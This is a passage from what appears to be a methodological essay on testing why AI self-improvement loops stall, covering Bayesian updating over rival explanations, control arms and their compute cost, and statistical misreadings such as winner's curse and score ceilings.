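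| Chance that extra compute fails | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Probability after it fails | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Chance that an exact verifier fails | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Probability after both fail | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.25 |

The chances of failure are below 1 even for the wrong explanations, because a change can help a loop without fixing its main fault. For example, the chance is 0.6 in the compute column because an exact verifier makes each rollout more useful, which may help a loop that has too few rollouts.

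After two failures, the probability of a limit on self-description has risen from 10% to 25%, but a lack of outside information is still twice as likely. The two tests could not change that ratio because each was equally likely to fail under either explanation. Suppose adding fresh data also fails, which has a probability of 0.1 if the loop lacks outside information and 0.7 otherwise. A limit on self-description then becomes the most likely of the four explanations, but its probability is still only 45%.

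Even 45% is too high, because the calculation assumes that exactly one of the four explanations is true. Suppose we give a starting probability of 0.2 to everything else, including pairs of faults and causes nobody has listed, and scale down the four explanations to make room. A single change rarely fixes a loop with two faults, so we assume each test has a 0.9 chance of failing in this new category. After the compute and verifier tests fail, the new category has a probability of 51% and self-description has 12%. After the data test also fails, the new category has 71% and self-description has 13%, only 5 points above the 8% it started with.

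Multiplying the chances also assumes that the tests fail independently under any one explanation. If the checkpoint is too damaged to learn from anything, all three will fail for the same reason, and the second and third failures add very little evidence.

A direct test of self-description is more informative. Suppose a true description restarts the loop and a sham one doesn't, and this result is six times as likely when self-description is the limit as when it isn't. In the original four-way calculation, this would raise the probability that self-description is the limit from 25% after two failures to 67%.

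### Positive evidence for a structural limit

A ceiling that depends on the ratio of the improver's capacity to the target's complexity would count in favour of a structural limit on self-description. We could measure capacity as the largest harness, in tokens, in which the improver reliably finds faults the experimenter has planted. We could measure complexity as the harness's size or the number of parts that affect one another.

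Suppose an improver with a capacity of 40,000 tokens levels off at 80% on a harness of 20,000 tokens, 70% on one of 40,000 and 60% on one of 80,000. These results alone are weak evidence that the ratio of capacity to harness size sets the ceiling, because larger harnesses may be harder for any improver. The experimenter should double the improver's capacity and run it on the largest harness. If the ratio sets the ceiling, the loop should level off near 70%. If only the harness's size matters, it should stay at 60%.

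Switching to a better model would change more than capacity, so it is safer to keep the same model and vary how much of the harness it can load at once. The harnesses should also start with the same score and differ only in how complicated their code is.

The relationship should get stronger as the loops run longer. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) found this pattern in image models trained to work with language models. The rank correlation between a predicted ceiling and the actual result rose from 0.83 after 10 passes over the data to 0.94 after 100. If the loops are only short of compute, the relationship should instead weaken as slower loops catch up.

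The second result would be a gain from self-description that the same compute and feedback can't produce on their own. The true description has to beat a sham description of the same length, as in the twin test. It also has to beat three other uses of the same total number of tokens: more proposals, more test runs, and having the improver write its own description from the logs. It should keep its lead when every arm gets 16 times the budget.

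Beating a sham does not show that feedback works better than starting over. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, had small models repair their own failed programs in 290 cases where eight earlier attempts had all failed. Showing a model its program with facts about the failure fixed 26 of them, 15 more than the sham, which showed the program with generic advice in the same format. Discarding the program and trying again from scratch, with the same output budget, also fixed 26.

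Wang and colleagues prove a result that helps to explain which gains compute and feedback can buy. Suppose a failure has two possible causes, each needing a different repair. Let λ be the probability of the first cause, and let β be the overlap between the evidence we would expect under each cause, from 0 if the evidence reveals the cause to 1 if it doesn't help at all. If the improver only rereads the evidence it has, its chance of choosing the wrong repair is at least

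λ(1 − λ)β²

With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, this is 16%, no matter how much time the improver spends. If it runs two new tests, each with an overlap of 0.5, the best possible choice is wrong at most 10% of the time (½ × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5).

A description that only summarises the logs can help the improver use its existing evidence better, but more compute might do the same. A description can help more if it adds evidence about the cause of the stall, which test runs can also provide. A structural limit becomes the better explanation only if the description helps more than either extra compute or test runs at every budget available to the experimenter. Even that result would only show a limit of present designs, because no finite set of runs can show that a larger budget or a new architecture would fail.

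### Controls and their cost

One unit is the compute used by one run of the unchanged arm. Four of the eleven arms use 16 units per run and the other seven use one, so running every arm once takes 71 units.

| Control | What it guards against | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal token budgets, including the evaluator's tokens | Extra compute hidden in another change | Mostly record-keeping |
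| Sham versions of the four arms with a description | Gains from any long, plausible text | 19 units |
| Five runs of every arm | Luck | From 90 to 450 units |
| Predictions fixed in advance | Choosing the explanation to fit the result | No compute |

Evaluation can use most of a loop's budget. In one run in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), proposing an improvement took about 15,000 tokens and evaluating it took about 45 million. Adding a 5,000-token description would increase the proposal tokens by a third but barely change the total. The sham text therefore adds few tokens, but each new arm needs its own evaluations. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) used a similar control to check whether the length of an instruction alone could change what coding agents did.

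The experimenter can save compute by repeating the low-compute arms more often than the high-compute ones. Estimating the interaction between compute and the verifier requires two arms of each kind. Running all four arms five times each uses 170 units of compute. Running the low-compute arms 12 times each and the high-compute arms three times each gives almost the same precision with 120 units.

Before running the verifier arms, the experimenter can also rescore old attempts. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) scored one set of attempts under several verifiers without running the agent again. If the old evaluator and the exact one prefer the same candidates, the verifier arm is less likely to help. However, rescoring can't show what the loop would have produced under a better evaluator.

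The resources needed depend heavily on the type of loop. Xu and colleagues spent $282 on training with at least three random seeds and $27 on evaluating an untrained model as a control. The control was worth the money because, with one answer per problem, the untrained model appeared to gain six problems and lose nine between two evaluations. The extra seeds were too, because for one self-training method the number of problems lost for each one gained ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 across seeds, so a single run could have shown either progress or decline. By contrast, Khatri and colleagues used 16,000 GPU-hours for each of their later comparison runs. If each unit used that much compute, 450 units would take 7.2 million GPU-hours, about 18 times the total for their whole study, so an experiment on a large training loop would need a much smaller copy of the loop.

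Each seed has to be a separate run of the whole loop. *OPERA* (2026) crossed two kinds of feedback with two kinds of instruction for agents running optical experiments, but its five seeds controlled only the simulator's data, so they don't measure how much the language model's choices vary from run to run.

Written predictions matter most when the results are mixed. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, registered their predictions before testing loops that keep any change that raises the score. As they predicted, final scores on the tasks used for selection were too high, by 13 to 20 points with 16 tasks and 1 to 5 points with 256. But using more tasks improved real performance on only one of the two benchmarks, and stricter rules for accepting changes did not beat the simple rule.

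The predictions should also specify when to measure. *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026) rightly compared its method for restarting a stalled model with continued ordinary training, and found an advantage of 4.9 points. But it used peak scores, and one rival method declined quickly after its peak. In the eleven-arm experiment, peak scores would favour whichever arms had the most checkpoints.

As a further control, the experimenter could make a healthy loop stall by cutting its rollouts, corrupting its evaluator or removing data, then check whether the results from the eleven arms point to the right fault. This follows a suggestion in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) to plant different faults that lead to similar failures and see whether a diagnosis can tell them apart. Each fault would need another set of runs, but reading the logs is a poor substitute. When Wang and colleagues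 planted faulty steps in recorded runs, a language model that read the records named the right step or a neighbouring one only 57% of the time.

### Common misreadings

An apparent gain from extra compute may come only from selecting the best of a larger number of noisy scores. If a loop tests 99 useless changes and its scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, Chen and colleagues' model gives the best score an expected lead of 7.5 points over the starting system. With 16 times as many changes, the expected lead is about 10 points. The extra compute appears to add about 2.5 points, but a test not used for selection would show no gain.

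If changing two factors together produces no improvement, that result applies only to the amounts tested. Suppose the model solved its remaining tasks in 0.01% of rollouts instead of 0.5%. Then 256 rollouts per task would find a correct solution for only 2.5% of those tasks. Changing compute and the verifier, separately or together, would fail to restart the loop, even though a much larger increase in compute might still do so.

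An interaction may exist even if the experiment doesn't detect one. With five runs per arm, the margin of error on the interaction is about 5 points either way. Reliably detecting an interaction of 3 points would take about 32 runs per arm.

An interaction can also appear just because the score has a maximum. Suppose two changes each halve a loop's errors. Starting from 60%, either one raises the score to 80%, and together they raise it to 90%. The separate gains add up to 40 points, but the pair gains only 30, so the changes seem to interfere even though each halves the errors whether or not the other is present. The experimenter should decide before the runs whether to compare points gained or the share of errors removed.
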